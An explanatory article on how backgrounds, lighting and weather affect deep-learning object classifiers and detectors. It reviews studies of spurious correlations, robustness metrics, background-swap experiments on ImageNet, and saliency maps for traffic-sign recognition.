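# How backgrounds, lighting and weather affect deep-learning object recognition, and whether diverse training data help

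## How recognition models learn from surroundings, and how robustness is measured

Object recognition is the branch of computer vision concerned with identifying things in images, such as a cow in a photograph or a stop sign beside a road. Since the early 2010s, the leading methods have used deep learning, in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers (a deep neural network) learns from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars also use these networks as their perception model, the part that turns sensor data into a description of the objects around the vehicle.

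Recognition covers two tasks. Image classification assigns one label to a whole image. Object detection finds each object in an image, draws a box around it and labels it. In both tasks, the background, which is everything in the image outside the object to be recognised, can affect the result. Context is the information the background gives about what the object is likely to be.

### How training picks up the background

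Training a classifier starts with photographs that people have labelled. The network takes in a photograph's pixel values and produces a score for every possible label. A formula called the loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct answer. The training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many photographs. *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021) describes the same cycle for detectors, which must also learn where to place the box around each object.

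In classification, the label "cow" does not mark which pixels belong to the animal. If grass helps predict the label, learning to respond to grass lowers the network's loss, just as learning to respond to horns or hooves would. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation that carries over to similar images can improve a model's score. People also use context, and react faster when an object appears where they expect it. But missing context reduces their accuracy much less than a network's, according to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

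Most models in the studies below are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the network can relate any patch to any other from its first layer. Because it lacks the convolutional network's built-in preference for local patterns, it needs more training data. Neither design includes a step that separates the object from its background.

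### Cows, camels and the ordinary test set

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels when most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass and the rest on sand, while 95% of the camels stand on sand and the rest on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" labels 95% of the photographs correctly. In a second collection with the proportions reversed, the same rule labels only 5% correctly, although the animals look the same.

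The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning that the feature predicts the label in the training data but not in some conditions of use. The change from the first collection to the second is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up under a stated distribution shift, and the grass rule has almost no robustness under this one.

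An ordinary test would not reveal the fault. Developers usually shuffle their photographs and set some aside for testing, so about 95% of the cows in the test set also stand on grass, and the rule scores about 95%. A better network, which recognised the animals by shape and labelled 92% of photographs correctly on any ground, would score lower on this test, though it would still score 92% on the reversed collection. In a small experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, a network learned to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared in two corners and the moons in the other two. It did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling destroys useful evidence. If 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another, the difference is a sign that the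 link between cows and grass is unstable, and mixing the two sets hides it.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on images from automatic wildlife cameras fixed at ten sites in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new images from those sites and 41% of images from nine other sites in the same region. The background cannot account for the whole gap, because when the researchers cropped each image to the animal, the error still rose from 8% at the training sites to 20% at the others. The sites also differed in lighting and camera type, and cropping does not remove those differences.

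### Why the simple cue wins, and when more data help

Theory gives some reasons why training may not find the animal's shape, even if shape predicts the label better than the grass does. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small two-layer network whose correct label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input, like the grass, matches the label in most examples. They proved that the network learns this third input first and exponentially fast, and that it then suppresses learning of the true rule. When exceptions to the spurious link are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that follow the link and zero on the exceptions, even with as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule on its own. With a fixed share of exceptions, as in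 the cow example, their simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the spurious one as well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar early advantage for the spurious feature in a different simplified model.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, in bits. The cost of a rule has two parts:

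total cost = length of the rule + number of images × extra bits per image to correct its errors

In the cow example, the grass rule is right 95% of the time, and correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per image. Suppose that a rule based on the animals' shape makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to describe (an arbitrary figure). The shape rule then needs fewer bits in total only if there are more than about 3,500 photographs. If the grass rule were right only 80% of the time, corrections would take 0.72 bits per image, and the shape rule would need fewer bits in total beyond about 1,400 photographs. In this example, weakening the correlation therefore has the same effect as collecting about two and a half times as much data.

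This is the basic theoretical case for diverse training data. As Marty and colleagues point out, more varied training environments reduce the amount of data a network needs before it stops relying on the shortcut. When they trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, the networks switched features roughly as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that, with enough data, a network can benefit from using complicated cues to where a picture comes from, and those cues fail in a new place. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe the shape of a cow or a cyclist, so a developer cannot use the theory to work out how many road images to collect.

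In the wildlife-camera study, adding more images from the same sites improved accuracy at new sites only slightly. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of the cropped images from each site, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, although the researchers expected the gap between familiar and new sites to narrow with many more than ten.

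### Scoring classifiers and detectors

The usual score for classification is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice of label is correct. It suits photographs of a single obvious object. In a cluttered scene it can be too strict, as Borji (2021) notes in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, because a label counts as wrong even when it correctly identifies another object in the picture.

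Researchers evaluate object detectors by comparing the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Plain accuracy does not work for detection because an image contains countless unlabeled places with no object, so there is no sensible way to count correct rejections.

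A pedestrian's true box might be 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000 pixels. Suppose the detector draws a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.60. At the common threshold of 0.50, the detection counts as correct. If the box were 20 pixels off, the IoU would be 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33, and the detector would have made two errors, a false box and a missed pedestrian.

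Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If a street scene contains ten pedestrians and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Each box has a confidence value, and a developer can raise recall by accepting less confident boxes, which usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all object classes, and mAP50 is its value when a box needs an IoU of at least 0.50 to count as correct. mAP50 runs from 0 to 1, though many papers give it as a percentage. Other papers report a stricter version that averages over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which gives lower figures that are not comparable with mAP50.

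A detector can have a good average score and still perform poorly at the setting that matters for safety. The detectors that Beery and colleagues tested had mAP50 scores of at least 0.70 even at new sites, but the researchers report a precision of only 1% at 95% recall. At that setting, the detectors found nearly every animal but produced about 99 false boxes for each correct one.

### Accuracy in bad conditions and accuracy kept

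Two measures of robustness are common. One is the model's score in the hard condition, such as its mAP50 in fog. The other is the share of its normal score that the model keeps, such as its score in fog divided by its score in clear weather.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, report both. They applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, including blur, noise, fog and snow, at five levels of severity to test images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled boxes. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) gives more recent results on a corrupted version of COCO, and *Robust Onion* (2026) tests newer detectors on pixelated COCO images. In each pair below, the detector with the higher score on degraded images keeps the smaller share of its normal score. All scores are percentages, and the shares for the two 2026 papers are calculated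 from their scores.

| Source | Detector | Normal images | Degraded images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| | Cascade R-CNN | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% |
| *Suppress and Diversify* | RetinaNet | 36.3 | 17.1 | 47.1% |
| | Cascade R-CNN | 40.5 | 18.9 | 46.7% |
| *Robust Onion* | YOLO-World M | 42.8 | 9.2 | 21.5% |
| | YOLO-World X | 46.7 | 9.6 | 20.6% |

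The rankings differ because the share a detector keeps depends on its score in clear weather, and a detector with a higher score can lose more points. In these pairs the shares differ by less than one percentage point, so they are close to ties, but in principle the rankings can disagree much more. A detector that scores 10 in clear weather and 9 in fog keeps 90% of its score but is useless in both. The score in fog is the one that matters for a pedestrian in fog, while the share kept is more useful for measuring how much harm a condition does.

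Both measures require a fair comparison. Photographs taken in real snow show different streets and traffic from those taken in sunshine, so part of any drop in performance may come from the change of scene. Adding artificial snow to a photograph keeps the scene the same, but the snow may not look realistic.

### Three causes of failure

A low score does not show why a detector failed. A detector may miss a pedestrian because the camera recorded almost no difference between the person and the road behind, as can happen in darkness or thick fog. This is plausibly part of why all three detectors in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) scored lowest on unlit highways. More training images cannot restore what the camera never captured, so the remedies are better sensors, more light, or a narrower operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which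 a driving system is meant to work.

In other cases the visual evidence is present but unfamiliar. Michaelis and colleagues show an image with added snow in which a detector misses objects that a person can still see clearly. Varied training data are most likely to help in such cases, though the improvement may not extend to conditions missing from the training data. The same paper cites earlier work in which networks trained on several kinds of distortion still did badly on new kinds.

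Context can also mislead when the object is in plain view. Beery and colleagues gave a commercial recognition service a photograph of a cow on a beach, and its five most confident labels included "Water" and "Beach" but no cow. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make similar mistakes. In one example from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a model describes a person as wet because there is a lake nearby. To correct this kind of error, the training data need unusual pairings of object and place, because adding more photographs with the usual pairings does not correct it.

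These causes often occur together. A cyclist on a dark country road may be poorly lit, riding an unfamiliar type of bicycle, and in a place where the training images showed only cars. To separate the causes, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time, which is hard. Borji raised accuracy on bananas from 27% to 70% by cropping photographs to the object, but cropping removes distracting surroundings and also makes the banana larger in the network's input, so the result doesn't separate the two effects. Xiao and colleagues instead cut objects out and pasted them onto other backgrounds. To control for the effects of the cutting, they made a second set of images with objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class.

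## ImageNet experiments that move objects onto unfamiliar backgrounds

Researchers measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds by editing photographs. They erase the object and keep its surroundings, or cut the object out and paste it onto a different background. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

### Naming an object that has been erased

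Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2017), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to name objects from their backgrounds alone. They used ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object, and turned every pixel inside the box black. They discarded training images in which the object took up more than half the picture, which left about 289,000. On 50,000 test images with the same black boxes, the network's top-1 accuracy was 14.4%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

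People did much worse than the network at this task. When the researchers merged the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones, volunteers named 18.4% of the missing objects and the network named 41.7%. When only the object was visible, people named 81.3% correctly and the network 75.3%.

The 14.4% figure shows that backgrounds carry information about the label, but not how much of it an ordinary network uses. An AlexNet trained on whole photographs scored only 3.8% on the blacked-out images. The black box also reveals the object's size and proportions. Xiao and colleagues estimated the effect of this in a test with nine broad classes, where guessing gives 11%. A network trained only on cut-out objects, with no backgrounds to learn from, still scored about 23% on background-only images.

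A network can become both better at using backgrounds and more robust to changes in them. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks and found that stronger ones were better at identifying an object from its background when a white patch covered the object. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, named 0.9% of the hidden objects, while a much larger network trained on far more images named 5.9%. The stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and replaced its background with plain white or a texture.

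### Swapping one background for another

Xiao and colleagues tested recognition of pasted objects with ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They compared accuracy when the background came from the object's own class with accuracy when it came from a randomly chosen class. The difference measures the effect of the background's class.

When trained on all of ImageNet, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 82.3% on images with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% on images with random backgrounds, a gap of 6.0 percentage points. When trained on only the nine classes, its gap was 14.3 points. Across all the networks, the gap was 6 to 14 points with full ImageNet training and 13 to 22 points with nine-class training.

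For 87.5% of the objects in this study, the researchers found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is the study's best-known number, but it measures the worst case rather than the error rate on a typical unfamiliar background. With random backgrounds, networks trained on the nine classes still labelled 54% to 78% of the images correctly. A few backgrounds were unusually misleading. One, taken from a photograph of an insect, led the network to answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

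In the same study, adding more ordinary photographs to the training data hardly changed the gap, even when the largest training set was sixteen times the size of the smallest. Training on objects with random backgrounds almost removed it. A network trained this way scored 71.5% on random backgrounds, compared with 53.6% for one trained on ordinary photographs. On ordinary photographs, however, it scored 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for the other network. Training on random backgrounds therefore lowers accuracy where the background is a reliable guide to the object, as it can be in some driving tasks. *ForAug* (2025) also trains classifiers on recombined objects and backgrounds, and reports improvements especially for small objects.

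Newer training methods have not closed the gap. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that Vision Transformers trained with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images, did worse on this measure than standard networks trained on ImageNet alone. The paper's own network, which masks parts of the image, had a gap of 2.4 points. The image encoder in *LeVLJEPA* (2026) was the most robust of those the paper compared, but it still scored 91.0% on same-class backgrounds and 79.8% on random ones, a gap of 11 points.

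### Grading the mismatch in ImageNet-OOC1k

ImageNet-9 treats a dog on a background from a bird image and a dog on a background from a fish image as the same kind of mismatch. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) introduces a larger test, ImageNet-OOC1k, in which the degree of mismatch varies.

The researchers cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes, using ImageNet photographs in which the objects already had detailed outlines. They filled the holes with an inpainting program, which generates plausible scenery. Automatic filling often left repeated textures or traces of the object, so a person chose the area to erase, repeated the filling where necessary and kept only scenes that looked right. This produced 1,137 empty backgrounds: 558 natural scenes, 533 scenes shaped by people, such as roads and rooms, and 46 others.

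Next they needed a distance between an object and a background. Each background takes the class of the object that it originally contained, so the scene behind a hen counts as a "hen" background. The problem then becomes one of measuring the distance between two classes, and for this the researchers used the weights of trained classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class. To score a class, the classifier multiplies the features it has computed from the image by that class's weights and adds up the results. Two classes with similar weights respond to similar features. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the weight lists for classes i and j, their distance in one classifier is

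D(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| × |uⱼ|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but these examples use two. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is zero and the distance is 1.

Bersch and colleagues calculated these distances in ten classifiers, five of them Vision Transformers and five convolutional networks. Distances spread out more in some classifiers than in others. To give each classifier equal influence, the researchers rescaled its distances to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then took the average:

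average distance(i, j) = [D′₁(i, j) + D′₂(i, j) + … + D′₁₀(i, j)] / 10

where D′₁ to D′₁₀ are the rescaled distances. A final rescaling made the averages run from 0 to 1. The nearest neighbours of "hen" on this scale are other birds, and those of "holster" are weapons.

For the main experiment, the researchers chose 260 backgrounds and pasted up to four cutouts from each of the 918 classes onto every one. Each object took up roughly half the width or height of the picture and sat in a random position. This produced 953,862 test images, which they sorted by how far the object's class ranked from the background's class.

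### How accuracy changes with distance

Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, Vision Transformers and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They first tested objects and backgrounds separately. When the object was on a plain black, plain white or random-noise background, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. Some of that loss may come from the artificial look of the images, and the rest from the missing context.

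Given only the background, six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average. This is close to the 14.4% that Zhu and colleagues found, although Zhu's network had trained on backgrounds and these models had trained on whole photographs. A filled-in scene probably helps the models because it looks more like a normal photograph than one with a black box in it. The filling might also add clues about the missing object. Xiao and colleagues therefore avoided inpainting programs based on deep learning, which might learn that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect. Checking the scenes by eye reduces this risk but can't exclude it.

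About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% expected by chance. For example, a model might classify a coastal scene with its animal removed as another sea animal or as "seashore".

When the researchers pasted in new objects, all 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew. Top-1 accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 furthest, with drops of 9 to 19 points depending on the model. CLIP followed the same trend, so training on captions did not remove the effect.

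Accuracy falls unevenly as mismatch increases. In the median model, a straight line fitted to the results falls by about 0.93 points per 100 ranks, or roughly 9 points over the whole range. The two ends differ by 14.5 points, so accuracy must change faster near at least one of them. The 14.5-point figure therefore overstates how much accuracy usually drops with a moderate increase in mismatch.

The decline is also an average, and individual backgrounds differed widely. The correlation between distance and accuracy was negative or zero for 184 of the 260 backgrounds and positive for the other 76 (29%), where accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related to the scene. Most of the backgrounds with a strong negative correlation were natural scenes, while scenes shaped by people were more common among the positive ones. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a natural scene may create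 stronger expectations about what belongs there, whereas many objects could plausibly appear in a room or a yard. They have not tested this explanation.

### Whether pasting explains the decline

Pasted objects can have hard edges, the wrong lighting or an odd size. These flaws could lower accuracy at every distance, but they would produce a false trend only if they worsened with distance. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the images, such as the object's position, size and outline. None had a correlation with distance rank stronger than 0.027. The area of the box around the object had the largest estimated effect in the direction of the decline, about 0.4 of the 14.5 points. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, adjusting for sharp changes in brightness and colour at the object's edge left the trend almost unchanged.

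Differences in difficulty between objects mattered more. A class unlike most others appears more often at large distances, so if its cutouts are also hard to recognise, accuracy will fall there even if the background does no harm. When the researchers adjusted for the average difficulty of each cutout and background, along with size and position, the decline shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9. All 35 models still showed a decline, but nearly a third of the original figure may have little to do with mismatch.

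These controls can't rule out visual clashes between particular objects and backgrounds. Photographs of related classes may have similar lighting, colours and camera angles, so a cutout of one bird may blend into another bird's background better than a cutout of a television would. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of such clashes from the effect of the mismatch in meaning.

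Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, checked the effect of pasting more directly by cutting each object out, pasting it back into its own photograph, and excluding any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. The experiment combined eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background. Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds, then tested that pairing on other classifiers with new photographs. Among the 14 that passed the pasting check, accuracy was 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Blurring or trimming the edges of the cutouts changed this 6.6-point drop by less than half a point.

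This is good evidence that backgrounds themselves affect accuracy, but most of the effect came from a few combinations. The largest losses were for airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. In the group used to choose the pairing, accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey. When Li removed airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea from the test, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by about 3 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to meet Li's own standard. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by more than about 2 points.

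### What the distance measures

The ImageNet-OOC1k result may be partly circular, because the distance was computed with weights from ten classifiers, and eight of those are also among the 35 models tested. If this overlap were producing the result, those eight should show the steepest decline. Their accuracy fell by 15.4 points on average, compared with 13.3 points for 21 models from unrelated families. The largest fall, 17.2 points, was in six models that belong to the same families as some of the ten but whose weights were not used.

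Bersch and colleagues also built a new distance from three networks trained on unlabeled images. They added a final layer to each network, trained that layer on ImageNet labels and used its weights as before. With the three combined, the average decline was 12.0 points, so the result doesn't depend on the original ten classifiers.

A subtler circularity remains. Every distance that gives a steady decline comes from weights trained to tell ImageNet classes apart, and classifiers use such weights to choose their answers. Background features that raise the score for "hen" also raise the scores of classes with similar weights, such as other birds. They help a classifier recognize a bird pasted onto that background much more than they help it recognize a holster. Part of the decline is therefore expected from the arithmetic of the last layer. The experiment still shows how large and widespread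 the effect is, but the distance describes how classifiers group classes, which may not match what a person would call related.

Other ways of measuring distance support this narrower reading. Bersch and colleagues kept the same images and model answers but sorted the images by different distances. One compared example photographs from each class. Another compared class names using the part of CLIP that processes text. A third counted the steps between two words in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

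| Source of the distance | Accuracy as distance increases |
|---|---|
| Weights of ten ImageNet classifiers | Falls by 14.5 points |
| Final layers added to three networks trained without labels | Falls by 12.0 points |
| Similarity of example photographs | Falls, then ends about 2 points above its start |
| Similarity of class names in CLIP | Falls, then rises above its start |
| Steps between words in WordNet | Falls, then rises again |

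Accuracy falls steadily as backgrounds become less related to the object only when distance is based on classifier weights. Distances based on words are closer to the ordinary meaning of "unrelated", and by that measure the most unrelated backgrounds are not always the hardest.

Object detectors show a similarly uneven pattern. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) measured how often objects and scenes occur together in a large set of photographs. Their scale is positive for pairs that occur together more often than by chance, such as pizza and a pizzeria, and negative for pairs that do so less often. When they pasted objects onto new scenes, five detectors did best on pairs near the middle of the scale. They found the same pattern in unedited photographs. Average precision was 23% to 35% lower for the least associated fifth of pairs than for the middle fifth, and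 6% to 14% lower for the most associated fifth. Pasting can't explain the pattern in unedited photographs, but differences in object size and clutter might contribute to it.

Li's two hardest combinations were trucks by the sea and airplanes with buildings. Only 2% of the truck photographs in Li's source collection show the sea, while 37% of the airplane photographs show buildings, yet the airplane combination was harder. These results also suggest that a developer who wants to collect useful new backgrounds can't simply look for the rarest ones.

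Varied backgrounds can help even when nobody knows which ones matter most. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a detector after adding about 11,000 edited images, roughly 9% of the training set. They tried five kinds of edit, which changed an object's background, size, angle or position. On ordinary test photographs, the retrained detectors missed 9% to 21% fewer objects than one trained without the edited images. Unlike Xiao's network, these detectors were trained with most of the ordinary photographs still in the set, which may be why they did not lose accuracy on normal scenes.

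### How Vision Transformers lose the object

Bersch and colleagues also investigated whether a model that answers wrongly has failed to detect the object, or has detected it and then lost it. They studied ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer that processes an image as 196 patches. An extra element, the class token, gathers information from the patches and produces the final answer. The researchers applied the network's final classification step to each patch separately, a technique known as the logit lens, to get a class for every patch, which the network does not normally calculate.

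The network's accuracy was 57.2% on 75,000 of the pasted images. An error counted as "found but lost" if at least 20 patches gave the object's correct class but the final answer was wrong. These cases made up 14.1% of the images, about a third of the errors. The correct class was usually the network's second choice, and it was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. In the last layer, the patches moved closer to the correct class while the class token moved away from it.

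In the other two-thirds of errors, fewer than 20 patches gave the correct class. These errors accounted for most of the fall in accuracy as distance increased, while losing the object at the last step explained only a small part. The same types of error appeared in four other Vision Transformers, including one that has no class token and averages the patches instead.

A patch can give the correct class without containing the object. The cutouts cover about a tenth of the picture on average, or about 20 patches. In the images that the network recognised most clearly, an average of 142 patches gave the object's class, so most of those patches must show background. In the found-but-lost cases, the average was about 54.

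Other studies have found the same spread of information. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) measured how often the patch most similar to a network's overall summary of the image lay inside the box around the object. The patch was inside the box in 43% of images for a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, compared with 68% for a convolutional network. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) found that some background patches in other Vision Transformers copy information from the class token. The patch readings in Bersch's experiment therefore show that the correct class was present in many parts of the network, but not that the network had located the object in 54 places. Bersch and colleagues say the cause of the found-but-lost errors is still unknown.

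They did test whether some of these errors could be corrected. Their method, called re-ranking, replaces the network's first choice with its second choice when three conditions hold:

- The scores of the two choices are close, less than 1.0 apart.
- The patches that support the second choice are more tightly grouped in the second-to-last layer. Their average distance from the centre of their group must be smaller by more than one patch width.
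- The two classes are more than 0.5 apart on the 0-to-1 distance scale, which prevents swaps between similar classes, such as two kinds of bird.

Suppose the network classifies a picture of a teapot pasted onto a beach as "seashore", with "teapot" a close second. If the "teapot" patches form a small cluster and the "seashore" patches are spread across the picture, the method changes the label to "teapot".

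Re-ranking corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others but made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net improvement of 5.7 points. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the three thresholds on the same images they used to measure the gain. With the same thresholds, accuracy on the four other Vision Transformers rose by only 0.9 to 1.9 points. In the smallest of these, re-ranking made more correct answers wrong than it corrected found-but-lost errors, and accuracy rose only because it also corrected other errors. All of these gains are on pasted images, in which the object and the background come from different photographs, and Bersch and colleagues present re-ranking as a way to study errors, not as a practical method.

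## Traffic signs on matching and random backgrounds

A road sign's surroundings are a clue to which sign it is. Warnings about wild animals usually stand beside country roads, and warnings about children usually stand in towns. A network that uses the surroundings may recognise signs better in ordinary places and worse in unusual ones. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (2025), Sielemann, Barner and colleagues measured both effects with computer-generated images of German signs.

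### Six datasets that differ in two ways

The effect of the background is hard to isolate with real photographs. Photographs of signs in towns and in the country also differ in light, distance, dirt and camera, and road authorities don't put wildlife warnings in city centres. Rendering, which generates an image from a three-dimensional model of a scene, let the researchers place any sign in any surroundings and draw its dirt, wear, pole, shadows and camera errors at random from the same ranges each time.

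The six datasets cover 82 classes of traffic sign: 25 circular, 25 triangular, 25 rectangular and 7 of other shapes. The backgrounds come from 140 panoramic photographs, half of towns and half of nature. In three datasets, each sign appears in the kind of place where German traffic rules make it most likely (matching backgrounds). In the other three, each sign appears against a panorama picked at random from all 140 (random backgrounds). Each group of three has one dataset that shows every sign from straight ahead, one with medium variation in camera angle and one with large variation. Every dataset has 500 training images and 600 test images per class, or 41,000 and 49,200 in total.

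The panorama also lights the sign, so the sign fits its surroundings better than the cutouts that Bersch and colleagues pasted onto photographs for ImageNet-OOC1k. But this means the sign is not fully isolated from the background. Thirteen of the 70 town panoramas show night scenes, compared with four of the 70 nature panoramas, so in the matching datasets the light on the sign is also a weak clue to its class.

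The results apply to real roads only if the rendered images are realistic. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the rendering program. A network trained only on rendered signs recognised 98.2% of the signs in a standard set of real German photographs, compared with 99.9% for a network trained on real ones. A network trained on real photographs recognised only 87.4% of rendered signs, so the two kinds of image still differ. The program also leaves out how real signs reflect headlights, which matters at night.

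### How SHAP and GradCAM estimate what a network used

Saliency methods map how much each part of an image is estimated to have contributed to the network's output. Developers often take a map concentrated on the object as evidence that the classifier is sound, and a map spread over the background as evidence that it relies on a spurious correlation. Sielemann and colleagues tested this interpretation with two methods, SHAP and GradCAM.

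SHAP hides parts of the image and records how the score for a label changes. Suppose an image has only two parts, a sign and the roadside around it. The network's score for the correct label is 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with only the sign, 0.3 with only the roadside and 0.1 with neither. Revealing the sign first adds 0.7 to the score, and revealing it second adds 0.6, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.65. The roadside adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.80, the full rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9.

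The researchers divided each image into a 7-by-7 grid. There are about 563 trillion ways to hide or show the 49 squares, so they used Kernel SHAP to estimate the values from a sample of 1,000 combinations.

GradCAM hides nothing. It uses the feature maps in a late layer of a convolutional network, each of which records how strongly one visual pattern is present at each place in the image. GradCAM calculates how much the score for a label would rise if each feature map became slightly stronger, and uses the result as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps:

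GradCAM value at one place = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the strengths of the patterns at that place and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. GradCAM sets negative totals to zero.

To turn a map into a single number, Sielemann and colleagues calculated the pixel ratio:

pixel ratio = sum of positive values on the sign / sum of positive values in the whole image

The rendering program supplies the exact outline of the sign. In the paper's example, the ratio is 0.8021, so about 80% of the positive contribution lies on the sign and the rest on the background. In the two-part example above, the ratio would be 0.65 / 0.80, or 0.81.

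These maps can be wrong. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found some saliency methods insensitive to the network's parameters or to the labels. *CASE* (2025) found that many GradCAM-type methods produce nearly identical maps for different labels, so a map may show where the object is without showing why the network chose its answer. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), testing what a model relies on requires altering the image, as SHAP does.

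A correct map can also look wrong. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X-rays in which every image with a tumour has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will learn to detect the cross, so a map that highlights the cross is accurate, but a person who expects to see the tumour highlighted will judge the map to be bad.

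### Pixel ratios by network and sign shape

Sielemann and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on each dataset: ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a newer design. They calculated the ratios below on the same 16,400 frontal images with matching backgrounds. A lower ratio means the method attributes more of the network's answer to the background.

| Network | Camera angles in training | SHAP, random training | SHAP, matching training | GradCAM, random training | GradCAM, matching training |
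|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Frontal | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| | Medium | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| | Large | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Frontal | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| | Medium | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| | Large | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
| ResNet-50 | Frontal | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| | Medium | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
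| | Large | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the ratio was lower after training on matching backgrounds. The difference was at most 0.026 with SHAP and 0.128 with GradCAM. Two of the three exceptions involve ResNet-50, whose ratios changed little. The third involves ConvNeXt-Small trained on frontal images. Matching backgrounds raised its ratio by 0.041 according to GradCAM but lowered it by 0.026 according to SHAP.

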